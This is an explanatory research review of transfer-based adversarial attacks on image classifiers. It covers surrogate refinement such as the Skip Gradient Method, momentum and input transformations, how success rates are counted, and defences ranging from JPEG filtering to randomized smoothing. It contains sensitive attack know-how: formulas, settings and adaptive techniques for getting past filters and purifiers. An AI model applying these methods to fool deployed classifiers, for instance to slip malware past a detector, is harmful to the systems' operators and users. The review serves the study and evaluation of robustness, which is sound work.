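# Transferred adversarial examples from refined surrogate models: performance against defences and in combination with other attacks

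## How transfer attacks work and how their success is counted

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image classification, the alteration, called the perturbation, is a faint pattern of noise spread over the whole picture. A person still sees the same dog or lorry, but the network returns a different label. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the perturbation directly. Owners of deployed systems mostly keep the weights private, so an outside attacker can either send the system many queries and adjust the image according to the answers, or mount a transfer attack, which needs no queries to craft the image. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the adversarial example on a model they do hold, the surrogate, and submits the finished image to the unseen target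 model, hoping that the target misclassifies it too.

Attackers sometimes cannot query the target model. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see, gives the example of malware that has to get past a victim's classifier when its author has no way to test it beforehand. Attacks without queries succeed less often, and researchers have published well over a hundred techniques for raising their success rate. Surrogate refinement is the group of techniques that alter the surrogate itself so that examples crafted on it transfer better. It is hard to tell from the published figures how well refinement works against a defended target and how much it adds to the other techniques, partly because of how the attacks run and partly because of what the usual success rate counts.

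### Why an example crosses from one network to another

According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in deep networks, also found that the same altered image could mislead more than one model. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), ranks the kinds of transfer by difficulty. Transfer is easiest between two copies of one architecture trained on different data, harder between different architectures that do the same task, and hardest between networks built for different tasks. Research on image classifiers mostly studies the second kind, using a surrogate and a target that have different architectures but are both trained on the public ImageNet collection.

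The usual explanation for transfer is that networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries near a given image. These boundaries are the surfaces in the space of all possible images where a model's answer switches from one label to another. A perturbation that carries the image over the surrogate's boundary therefore often carries it over the target's as well. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that adversarial inputs fill a connected region of about 25 dimensions, that two models share a significant fraction of those regions, and that the models' boundaries lie close together in arbitrary directions, harmful or harmless. They also constructed cases in which transfer does not occur. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) mentions two other explanations: networks may rely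 on the same fragile features of the data, or they may all behave in a nearly linear way. These explanations are compatible, and all imply that a perturbation will transfer if it exploits what networks have in common rather than a quirk of the surrogate, which is the basis for most of the engineering.

### The attack loop

Crafting an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. Write x for the original image, y for its true label, x′ for the altered image and J for the loss, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the true label. The attacker looks for the x′ that solves

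maximise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget, commonly 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. Ideally J would be the target's loss, but the attacker cannot compute that and uses the surrogate's loss instead. This substitution is what makes transfer difficult.

The simplest solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel once, by the full ε, in the direction that raises the loss. An iterative version (I-FGSM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Iteration makes the attack stronger on the surrogate but weaker on other models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) crafted examples on the network Inception v3 and tested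 them on a related network, Inception v4. With a single step, the examples fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the target on 28.2%. With ten small steps, they fooled the surrogate every time but the target on only 22.8% of images. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, because the greedy iteration reaches regions of high loss that exist only in the surrogate.

Their remedy, MI-FGSM (the letters MI stand for "momentum iterative"), became the standard baseline of the field. It starts with x₀ = x and g₀ = 0 and repeats two lines T times:

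gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The term ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) is the gradient at the current image. The surrogate's weights stay fixed while the pixels change, the reverse of training. Dong and colleagues noticed that gradients vary a good deal in size from step to step, so they put them on one scale by dividing each by its ‖·‖₁, the sum of its absolute values. The vector g accumulates these normalised gradients, and the decay factor μ sets how quickly the influence of earlier ones fades. With μ = 0, the method is the plain iterative attack. With μ = 1, the usual setting and roughly where transfer peaked in their tests, g is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. The sign function discards magnitudes, so each pixel moves up or down by the same amount α. With α = ε/T, ten steps of 1.6 cannot exceed the budget of 16. Implementations with larger steps clip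 the image back into the permitted range.

On the same pair of networks, the momentum version fooled the target on 48.8% of images, more than twice the rate of the plain iterative attack, and still fooled the surrogate on every image. Dong and colleagues showed that successive steps point in more similar directions under momentum. They argued that this steadiness carries the image past regions where only the surrogate is fooled. They also offered a second explanation, and both may be true: steadier steps produce a larger total perturbation across all pixels, even though no single pixel exceeds its limit.

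The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that it succeeds if the model returns any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the label in advance, puts it in place of y, and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for the chosen label falls. This small change makes the attack much harder, so a success rate for one kind of attack is a poor guide to the other. Many directions, including random ones, lead out of the correct region, whereas a targeted attack has to find features that the target model associates with one particular class. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, found that targeted examples crafted with ordinary momentum transferred less than 3% of the time, however many steps they allowed. Because targeted attacks are harder, researchers give them more steps. For example, Wang, Ge and colleagues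 (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allow 300 steps for a targeted attack and 10 for an untargeted one.

### Where each family of technique acts

Each iteration of the attack feeds an image to a surrogate model, computes a loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels, and uses that gradient to adjust the image. Zhao and colleagues classify published techniques by which parts of this process they change.

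| Part of the loop | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient update | How past and present gradients combine into a step | Momentum, as in MI-FGSM |
| Input | The surrogate receives a randomly altered copy T(x′) in place of x′ | Diverse Inputs (DI): random resizing and padding |
| Loss | A distance between internal features replaces the classification loss | Feature Importance-aware Attack: disrupts the features that matter most to the decision |
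| Surrogate | A refined model f′ replaces the original f | Smoother activation functions inside the network |

Two groups of methods fit the table less well. Some researchers train a generator, a separate network that produces the perturbation in one pass, so they don't need the loop at attack time. Others attack several surrogates at once, reasoning that an image that fools many models probably exploits a weakness they share. Wang and colleagues treat these ensemble attacks as a separate category, while Suya and colleagues include them in surrogate refinement, so a reader comparing surveys should check what each category includes.

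Surrogate refinement proper takes three forms, though a single method may combine them.

An attacker can change the surrogate's weights so that its examples transfer better. Training on adversarial examples, stopping training early, and training on softened labels instead of hard ones have all worked. Adversarial Weight Tuning, a recent method, keeps adjusting the weights while the attack runs.

An attacker can also keep the weights and change the forward pass, the computation that turns an image into a prediction. Intrinsic Adversarial Attack (IAA) replaces the network's ReLU functions, which set negative values to zero, with a smooth curve called Softplus. It also rescales the residual branches, the side computations whose output each block adds to its input. Other methods add random noise to the surrogate's internal feature maps. Changing the forward pass usually changes the gradient too,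 because the gradient is calculated from it.

The remaining form changes only the backward pass, so the surrogate's predictions stay the same. A network computes its gradient by the chain rule, multiplying together one factor for each layer from the loss back to the pixels, and an attacker can change these factors. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) skips some of the ReLUs in the backward pass, so gradient flows through units where the correct derivative is zero. The resulting gradient is wrong for the surrogate, but it can work better for attacking the target.

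According to Zhao and colleagues, most of this work assumes that a smoother surrogate yields more transferable images. The surrogate's accuracy seems to matter less than one might expect, because a poor classifier can still have gradients that are useful for crafting these images. When they refined a ResNet-50 network by the IAA recipe, its accuracy on their test images fell from 100% to 34.9%, but 99.5% of the examples crafted on it fooled another network, DenseNet-121, compared with 79.6% of those crafted on the unrefined ResNet-50.

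The families change different parts of the loop, so an attacker can combine several in one attack, which is what stacking means here. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) write this combination as a single formula, where the attacker maximises the average of a chosen loss over random transformations T, computed on a surrogate that may be modified. In the notation above, each step uses the gradient of J(f′(T(x′)), y), and momentum accumulates it as before.

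These techniques can be combined, but their benefits may not add up. Input transformations and refined surrogates both aim to stop the attack from overfitting to one network, and they are less distinct than they appear in the table. Lin and colleagues, as reported by Gu and colleagues, argue that a model which receives a transformed image can count as a new model, f(T(·)), so attacking over many transformations resembles attacking an ensemble. If both techniques reduce the same overfitting, adding the second may help little.

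### What the success rate counts

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the proportion of adversarial images that the target misclassifies. Both Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues define it this way. The measure does not account for whether the target classified the original images correctly. If the test set includes images that the target misclassifies even when unaltered, nearly all of them will count as successes for the attack.

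Take an invented case. A defended classifier has a clean error rate of 38%, meaning that it mislabels 380 of 1,000 unaltered test images. An attack on all 1,000 then scores a success rate of 44%. The target now errs on 440 images, and the attack accounts for a net 60 of them, which is 6 percentage points. Measured against the 620 images that the target first classified correctly, the attack has broken about 10%. In general, with success rate S and clean error rate E, the corrected figure is

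(S − E) / (1 − E)

The correction changes comparisons between attacks more than individual scores. Another attack with a 41% success rate on the same classifier looks nearly as good as the one at 44%, but its net gain is half as large, at 3 points compared with 6.

Subtraction gives only a net figure, because perturbing an image that the target already mislabels occasionally makes the target classify it correctly. If that happened to 20 of the 380 mislabelled images, the attack must have caused 80 new errors, not 60. The corrected rate is therefore a lower bound on the damage, and only an image-by-image count gives the exact number.

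Real figures show the same trap. For their main tests Zhao and colleagues chose 5,000 images that four ordinary networks all classified correctly, so on those networks the clean error is zero and the success rate means what it appears to mean. The defended models made mistakes on the same images. One model that its developers had hardened by adversarial training, that is, by training it on adversarial examples, classified only 77.8% of the unaltered images correctly, for a clean error rate of 22.2%. The Skip Gradient Method, an early form of surrogate refinement, scored a success rate of 22.7% against that model, which is half a point of actual effect. The plain iterative attack scored 22.1%, slightly *below* the clean error rate. Dong and colleagues had avoided the problem by testing only images that all seven of their models, defended ones included, classified correctly, on the ground that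 success means little otherwise. When MI-FGSM, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, scored 7.8% against their most resistant model, all 7.8 points belonged to the attack. The smaller number reports the larger effect. (The targets differ, so this says nothing about which attack is better.)

Defences often reduce a model's accuracy, so the correction tends to matter most for defended targets, where raw success rates are low and small differences get the most attention. It hardly matters for targeted attacks, because a model with a thousand labels will rarely predict the attacker's chosen label by chance.

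Some researchers use other measures under similar names. Gu and colleagues define a fooling rate as the fraction of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. An attack that often fails on its own surrogate can score well by this measure but badly by the usual one. Suya and colleagues note that a success can also be counted whenever the target's prediction differs from its prediction on the clean image, whether or not that earlier prediction was correct. These definitions give the same result when both models classify every clean test image correctly and every adversarial example fools the surrogate. Otherwise, results that use different definitions cannot be compared directly.

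### What a claim about stacking has to show

Suppose that a refined surrogate alone fools a target on 50% of images, a random input transformation alone on 70%, and the two together on 71%. (The numbers are again invented, with a clean error rate of zero.) The combination gains 21 points over the refined surrogate but only one over the transformation. A paper that reported only the first comparison would make stacking look very effective, even though refinement added almost nothing to the transformation.

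The claim therefore requires comparing the combination with each component alone. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of the same group's study, that papers often compare a new technique plus an old one with the old one only. Their example is Admix, which blends a little of another image into the input. The paper that introduced Admix compared Admix plus an older scaling method with the scaling method alone, but never compared Admix alone with the scaling method. Such a test shows that adding Admix to the scaling method helps, but not whether Admix is the better of the two.

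Comparisons between attacks also have to use the same amount of computation. Input transformations commonly average the gradient over several random copies of the image at each step, and each copy needs its own forward and backward pass through the surrogate. Ten steps therefore take 10 gradient computations with one copy and 200 with twenty. In the later version of their study, Zhao and colleagues compared DI with Variance Tuning, a newer method that averages over copies with added noise, using Inception v3 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as target. With twenty copies each, DI reached 76.46% and Variance Tuning 68.62%. DI with only one copy reached 65.38%, so Variance Tuning appeared better when it alone used twenty copies.

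When an attack combines a refined surrogate with an input transformation, the transformation alone should be tested with as many copies of each image as the combination uses. It is harder to give the refined surrogate alone an equal budget, because it gains little from extra copies or steps. Identical copies of an image yield identical gradients unless the surrogate itself contains randomness. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks level off within about ten steps and may get worse after that, so extra steps don't help much either. The comparison with the transformation alone therefore better shows what refinement adds.

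Counting gradients misses some of the computation an attack needs. Retraining a surrogate may take days, although the attacker does it only once for all images, while changing the backward pass adds almost no computation. Suya and colleagues prefer to compare attacks at equal running time because they think a real attacker cares about succeeding within a deadline, not about the number of iterations. They found that some attacks do notably better when compared this way. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to at least report the computational overhead.

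Even a fair test can be uninformative if the target is too easy to fool. If a transformation alone already fools the target on 99% of images, refining the surrogate can add at most one percentage point, so the result cannot show whether refinement is useless or excellent.

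## The defences used in these tests

Undefended classifiers are often too easy to fool, so researchers also test attacks on defended ones. A defence can change the classifier f itself or process each image first with a filter g, so that the system returns f(g(x′)). Luo, Ge and Wang (2025) tested the attack in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* against eight defences that recur in this literature, the newest from 2020. Several come from a defence contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, which scored each entry on images that the competing attacks had produced.

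### Filtering the image

JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave. It rounds the fine, high-frequency waves most coarsely because people hardly notice them. Much of an adversarial perturbation is also fine and faint, so the rounding may remove it. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, also noted that classifiers learn from photographs that were already JPEG files. They argued that a perturbation almost certainly breaks the regularities that JPEG leaves in an image, and that recompressing may restore them.

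Dziugaite and colleagues tested JPEG recompression against single-step (FGSM) examples crafted on the target itself, a network that classified 58% of clean images correctly. At a perturbation budget of 1, accuracy fell to 23%, and recompression at quality 75 brought it back to 48%. At a budget of 10, recompression raised it only from 9% to 17%. The benefit came from where JPEG makes its changes. When the researchers scattered changes of the same sizes at random over the image, accuracy dropped to 7%. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the gain mainly to the loss of high-frequency content. Dziugaite and colleagues did not report clean accuracy after recompression, though the network's confidence in its top label fell somewhat.

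Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value with fewer bits, so that nearby values merge. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, take a value v between 0 and 1 and compute, for a depth of i bits,

q(v) = round((2ⁱ − 1) · v) / (2ⁱ − 1)

At 3 bits, eight levels remain, about 36.4 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For example, a pixel might have a value of 100, and an attacker might be allowed to change it by up to 16.

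| Value before the filter | Multiplied by 7/255 | Rounded | Value after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (lowered by 16) | 2.306 | 2 | 72.9 |
| 91 (lowered by 9) | 2.498 | 2 | 72.9 |
| 92 (lowered by 8) | 2.525 | 3 | 109.3 |
| 100 (unaltered) | 2.745 | 3 | 109.3 |
| 116 (raised by 16) | 3.184 | 3 | 109.3 |

The filter erases every permitted increase and every decrease of up to 8. A decrease of 9 or more crosses a rounding threshold and becomes a change of 36.4, which is more than the attacker was allowed to make. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 16 in a given direction crosses a threshold for about 44% of them (16 divided by 36.4). The filter therefore makes a perturbation patchier without making it smaller on average. At 4 bits the levels are 17 apart, so about 94% of such changes cross a threshold.

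Xu and colleagues' results on ImageNet suggest that the kind of attack matters as well as its size. They crafted the examples on the target network without taking the filter into account. Reduction to 4 bits restored the right label on 84% of images from one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works. After the same reduction, the network classified only 5% of the single-step examples and 4% of the iterative ones correctly, although neither attack had changed any pixel by more than about two levels. Transfer attacks of the MI-FGSM type belong to the same family as the single-step and iterative attacks, which push an image well past the decision boundary. The filter lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 69.7% to 68.0% at 4 bits and to 69.4% at 5 bits.

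Random resizing and padding defends a network by moving the perturbation out of alignment with it. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resize a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then place it at a random position inside a black frame 331 pixels wide. For each image, the system randomly picks one of 12,528 possible arrangements. The defence requires no training. With it in place, accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.3% on images that every network in the study had classified correctly.

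Diverse Inputs (DI), the random transformation described in the previous section, applies the same operation during the attack. An attack that uses DI is therefore already optimised against this defence, even if it was not designed for that purpose.

### Purifying the image

Purification replaces the fixed filter with a trained network. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) won the 2017 contest. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it, and judged the result by how closely its pixels matched the clean image. On examples crafted on the classifier it protected, at a budget of 16, this network reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8% because the small remaining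 perturbation grew as it passed through the layers.

HGD keeps the denoiser D and changes what it has to minimise:

‖fₗ(D(x′)) − fₗ(x)‖₁

Here fₗ is the output of one of the classifier's last layers. The denoised image now has to produce nearly the same output at that layer as the clean image, instead of matching it pixel by pixel. Liao and colleagues made 210,000 training images from 30,000 photographs, using single-step and iterative attacks on three networks with budgets from 1 to 16. One of the three was Inception v3, a common surrogate in transfer research, so HGD was trained on much the same perturbations that later tests use against it. A later comparison of 23 attacks examines the claim that defences overfit the perturbations in their training data. The earlier version, with the pixel-based loss, reduced clean accuracy from 76.7% to 75.3%.

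The neural representation purifier (NRP) is not trained on any particular classification attack. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, trained it on 25,000 photographs by repeating two steps. First, an attack alters each photograph, within the budget, to move its internal features in a fixed VGG network as far as possible from those of the original. This attack starts from random noise and uses no labels. The purifier then learns to restore the photograph. Its loss combines the distance between VGG features, the distance between pixels, and the score from a critic network that learns to distinguish restored images from real ones. The critic helps restore fine texture, which protects accuracy on clean images.

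HGD adds a correction to the input image, while NRP rebuilds the whole image. Naseer and colleagues left out a direct connection from NRP's input to its output because it could carry the perturbation through. They reported that a strong attack crafted on several surrogates at once had a success rate of 31.9% against NRP, compared with 82.6% against the best earlier defence.

DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. The defence adds random noise to the incoming image, enough to drown the perturbation, and then has the diffusion model remove it. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, an attack that borrows the same mathematics, give the noising step in a form that can be written here as

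√a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z

where z is standard Gaussian noise and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. Suppose that a is 0.8 and that pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models. A perturbation of 16 out of 255 is then 0.125 and shrinks to 0.112, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.447, four times as large. The model that removes the noise has learned from ordinary photographs, so DiffPure needs no adversarial examples and has none to overfit. Its weakness is that the noise also drowns real detail, which the model then has to invent. More noise removes more of the perturbation but costs more clean accuracy.

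### Changing the classifier

Adversarial training leaves the image alone and changes the weights θ of the classifier. It solves a problem with one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation attacks the current network. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low on the attacked images, averaged over the training data (the E in the formula). The two steps alternate throughout training, which makes it slow. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), for instance, runs the inner attack for 30 iterations.

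Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. Naseer and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76% to 64% after adversarial training at a perturbation budget of only 2, far below the 16 usual in transfer tests. A later section examines whether refined surrogates can fool current adversarially trained models.

Tramèr and colleagues devised ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier partly on adversarial examples made with other networks whose weights stay fixed. A network trained only on single-step attacks against itself can lower its loss by distorting its own gradients so that those attacks are weak, without becoming any harder to fool. It cannot weaken examples made with another network in this way. Because those examples are transferred, this is the only defence here that trains the classifier directly on the kind of attack used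 in the tests.

Tramèr and colleagues released an ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2, which was trained on single-step examples from itself and from Inception v3. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, measured its clean accuracy at 80.3%. Single-step attacks run on the model itself reduced accuracy to 69.15%, and an iterative attack reduced it to 5.07%. Transferred examples do much less damage, so resistance to them is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who has the weights. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, MI-FGSM examples from Inception v3 fooled an ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 on 39.8% of images and an ensemble-trained one on 7.7%.

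Randomized smoothing is the only one of these defences that comes with a proof. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. Suppose that the winning label takes a share p of the votes, more than half. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, measured as ordinary Euclidean distance over all pixel values, the share can fall at worst to

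Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label keeps its majority as long as this stays above one half, which gives the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

No perturbation shorter than the radius R can change the answer, however the perturbation was produced. In practice, the operator estimates p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. Raising σ increases R for a given share of votes, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

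This radius is tiny compared with the perturbations in transfer tests. With σ at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 99% of the votes, R is about 1.16. An image 299 pixels square has 268,203 colour values, and changing all of them by 16 out of 255 moves it a distance of 32.5. Spread evenly over the image, the certified distance allows a change of little more than half a level per value, so the certificate does not explain why a smoothed classifier withstands an attack with a budget of 16.

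### Attacks that ignore the defence

The figures below come from Luo and colleagues, who crafted all the examples on Inception v3 at a budget of 16. Their own attack, SAFER, disrupts a network's internal features.

| Target | MI-FGSM success rate (%) | SAFER success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-v2, undefended | 39.8 | 85.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarial training | 7.7 | 31.5 |
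| JPEG compression | 29.6 | 76.4 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 23.4 | 49.7 |
| Random resizing and padding | 7.9 | 34.5 |
| HGD | 5.1 | 24.1 |
| NRP | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Randomized smoothing | 28.9 | 35.3 |

These scores do not rank the filters, because each score also depends on the classifier behind the filter. Xie and colleagues' second-place contest entry put random resizing on top of an ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2. If Luo and colleagues used the same arrangement, the random layers added almost nothing, since the ensemble-trained network does as well without them, but in the contest those layers raised the score from 0.773 to 0.924. This may be because random resizing mainly disrupts perturbations fitted closely to one network, such as those made by an attacker who has the network behind the filter. A transferred example already works on a network it was not made for, so a slight change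 of scale is unlikely to stop it.

SAFER more than doubles the score of MI-FGSM on most of these targets but adds only about six points against randomized smoothing. Part of the 28.9% is probably the smoothed classifier's own error on clean images, which a raw success rate includes.

These attacks are computed without the defence. The attacker maximises a loss on the surrogate, which doesn't include the filter g. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and maximises J(f(g(x′)), y), the loss of the whole system. A defence that does well against the first kind of attack may give no protection against the second. The labels in older papers can obscure this difference. Liao and colleagues called some of their tests white-box because the attacker had the classifier's weights, but the attacker ignored the denoiser, and they concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right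 word. Guo and colleagues call the same arrangement grey-box, and found JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction weak even against an attacker who did not know about the filter.

An adaptive attacker can get past rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, by applying the filter in the forward pass and treating it as if it did nothing in the backward pass. Backward-pass refinement likewise uses a backward pass that does not match the surrogate's forward pass. Some filters can be defeated without a gradient. Xu and colleagues point out that an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51 looks plain grey to a person, but one-bit reduction turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. They therefore propose using the filter to detect attacks, by comparing the classifier's outputs with and without it, rather than as a defence by itself.

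In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), an adaptive attack on one-bit reduction succeeded on every test image of handwritten digits. It needed an average distortion of 3.86, compared with 1.38 without the filter, so the defence made the attack more conspicuous.

Random filters are harder to adapt to because the attacker cannot know which arrangement will be used. Xie and colleagues considered it computationally impossible to attack all 12,528 arrangements at once, so they let the attacker optimise over 21. With Inception v3 behind the random layers, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 96.9% when the attacker ignored the layers to 62.9% when the attacker allowed for them. For single-step examples at a budget of 10, it fell from 52.4% to 32.8%. An attacker can also draw new arrangements at every step and average the gradients. By 2020, Naseer and colleagues were describing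 input-processing defences as broken in white-box settings, and *Adversarial Examples* reaches the same conclusion about bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and similar transformations.

In more recent white-box work, *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) put JPEG compression, NRP and two other filters in front of adversarially trained classifiers and attacked them with a learned mixture of ten older methods. Against one robust model for small images, the success rate averaged 99.77% over the tests with and without filters. The attack limits how different the image looks, not how much each pixel may change, so this figure does not carry over to a fixed per-pixel budget of 16.

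DiffPure is hard for an adaptive attacker to break because its noise is random and the gradient has to pass through a long chain of denoising steps, which take a great deal of memory to store. Attackers have saved memory by recomputing the steps as needed, and have handled the randomness by averaging gradients over several runs. These attacks have reduced DiffPure's accuracy to well below the figures first published for it. A transfer attack uses neither technique, so its failure against DiffPure is weak evidence that the defence is sound. If it succeeds, that is stronger evidence of a weakness, because the attacker did not know the defence was there.

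## Changing the backward pass in convolutional networks: the Skip Gradient Method and its successors

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) inserts a single constant into the surrogate's backward pass. Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed it in *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) for ResNets and related networks, in which the gradient has many routes back to the image. Two later methods, linear backpropagation (LinBP) and the Backward Propagation Attack (BPA), repair other parts of the gradient. The methods' developers reported the results below between 2020 and 2023. These results are best read as a historical record, because Wang and colleagues found in a 2026 benchmark that some published transfer attacks fail to beat established baselines under equal conditions.

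### The gradient through a chain of residual blocks

A ResNet is a chain of residual blocks. Each block computes a correction f to its input z and adds it to that input:

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ)

The layers that compute f are the residual module, and the direct path that carries zᵢ around them is the skip connection. The derivative of the block is 1 + ∂fᵢ₊₁/∂zᵢ, where the 1 comes from the skip connection. For three blocks, the chain rule gives

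∂J/∂z₀ = ∂J/∂z₃ · (1 + ∂f₃/∂z₂) · (1 + ∂f₂/∂z₁) · (1 + ∂f₁/∂z₀)

In a real network, these derivatives are matrices and the 1 is the identity matrix. Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each route from the loss back to the input, because at every block a route goes either through the module or around it. SGM multiplies each module's derivative by a decay factor γ, between 0 and 1:

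∂J/∂z₃ · (1 + γ ∂f₃/∂z₂) · (1 + γ ∂f₂/∂z₁) · (1 + γ ∂f₁/∂z₀)

The gradient along a path through k residual modules is reduced to γᵏ times its original size, while the gradient along the path that uses only skip connections is unchanged.

Suppose every z is a single number, ∂J/∂z₃ is 1, and the modules of the first, second and third blocks have derivatives of 0.4, −1.6 and 0.5. With γ = 0.5, the eight routes add up as follows.

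| Modules on the route | Number of routes | Ordinary contribution | Weight under SGM | Contribution under SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.70 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 3 | −1.24 | 0.25 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.32 | 0.125 | −0.04 |
| Total | 8 | −1.26 | | 0.30 |

The sign has flipped, so if z₀ were a pixel, the ordinary attack would darken it and SGM would brighten it. Shrinking the whole gradient would have changed nothing, because the attack uses only the sign of each entry. SGM works by changing the relative weights of the routes.

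Wu and colleagues got the idea from an experiment on the last three blocks of ResNet-18. They ran the plain iterative attack at a budget of 16 and tested the examples on VGG-19, a network without skip connections. Examples made with the ordinary gradient fooled VGG-19 52.52% of the time, and those made with a gradient that bypassed the last two modules fooled it 62.10% of the time. They believe that skip connections carry low-level information, which differs less between networks than the high-level features computed in the modules. Their evidence for this is indirect, because they measured success rates and not the features themselves.

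### SGM against undefended targets

For the main tests, Wu and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), a version of the plain iterative attack that clips the image back into the budget after each step. They took ten steps of size 2 with a budget of 16, on 5,000 ImageNet images. With γ at 0.5, SGM raised the success rate against Inception v3 with all eight surrogates. The gain was smallest with ResNet-18 (from 23.2% to 28.9%) and largest with the DenseNets, which have far more skip connections. With DenseNet-201, the rate rose from 36.0% to 65.5%.

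The attack's success rate depends heavily on γ. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it reached 44.8% against Inception v3 with γ at 0.5 and 57.2% with γ at 0.2. DenseNet surrogates did best at about 0.5, and stronger decay made them worse, perhaps because the attack then loses too much information about the image's class. The attacker cannot tune γ on an unseen target, but Wu and colleagues found that the best value depends mainly on the surrogate, so the attacker can tune it against another model they hold.

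They then combined SGM on DenseNet-201 with momentum (MI) and with Diverse Inputs (DI), the random resizing and padding described earlier. These averages over their six other undefended targets are calculated from the published figures.

| Attack on DenseNet-201 | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| MI | 63.4 |
| DI | 63.9 |
| SGM | 70.1 |
| MI + SGM | 79.8 |
| DI + SGM | 80.6 |
| MI + DI | 79.5 |
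| MI + DI + SGM | 87.4 |

Wu and colleagues compared MI + SGM only with MI, and DI + SGM only with DI, and found gains of 16 to 17 points. SGM alone is stronger than either MI or DI, but the combinations still gain about 10 points over its scores, which appear in a different table. The comparison with DI is also fair in computation, because DI uses a single altered copy per step.

They did compare the three-part attack with its stronger component, MI + DI. SGM added 7.8 points to MI + DI, less than half of what it added to DI alone. A ceiling effect on the easier targets may explain some of this drop, but against Inception-ResNet-v2, where MI + DI scored only 71.1%, SGM added 9.5 points to MI + DI, compared with 20.2 to DI alone.

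### SGM against ensemble adversarial training

Wu and colleagues also attacked three networks defended by ensemble adversarial training, this time with 20 steps. They included Translation Invariance (TI), an input transformation designed for such targets. Gu and colleagues explain that TI was motivated by the observation that different networks rely on different regions of an image, especially if they are adversarially trained. TI therefore seeks a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shift would be slow, so the attack blurs one gradient with a small kernel, which has nearly the same effect.

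The table gives success rates against the most resistant of the three targets, the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2. In the last column, the attack used ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 together as surrogates.

| Attack | From ResNet-152 (%) | From DenseNet-201 (%) | From three surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.0 | 10.4 | 23.5 |
| DI | 17.3 | 21.6 | 46.4 |
| SGM | 20.0 | 29.4 | 51.2 |
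| TI | 38.2 | 34.3 | 66.2 |
| TI + SGM | 44.0 | 39.3 | 77.8 |

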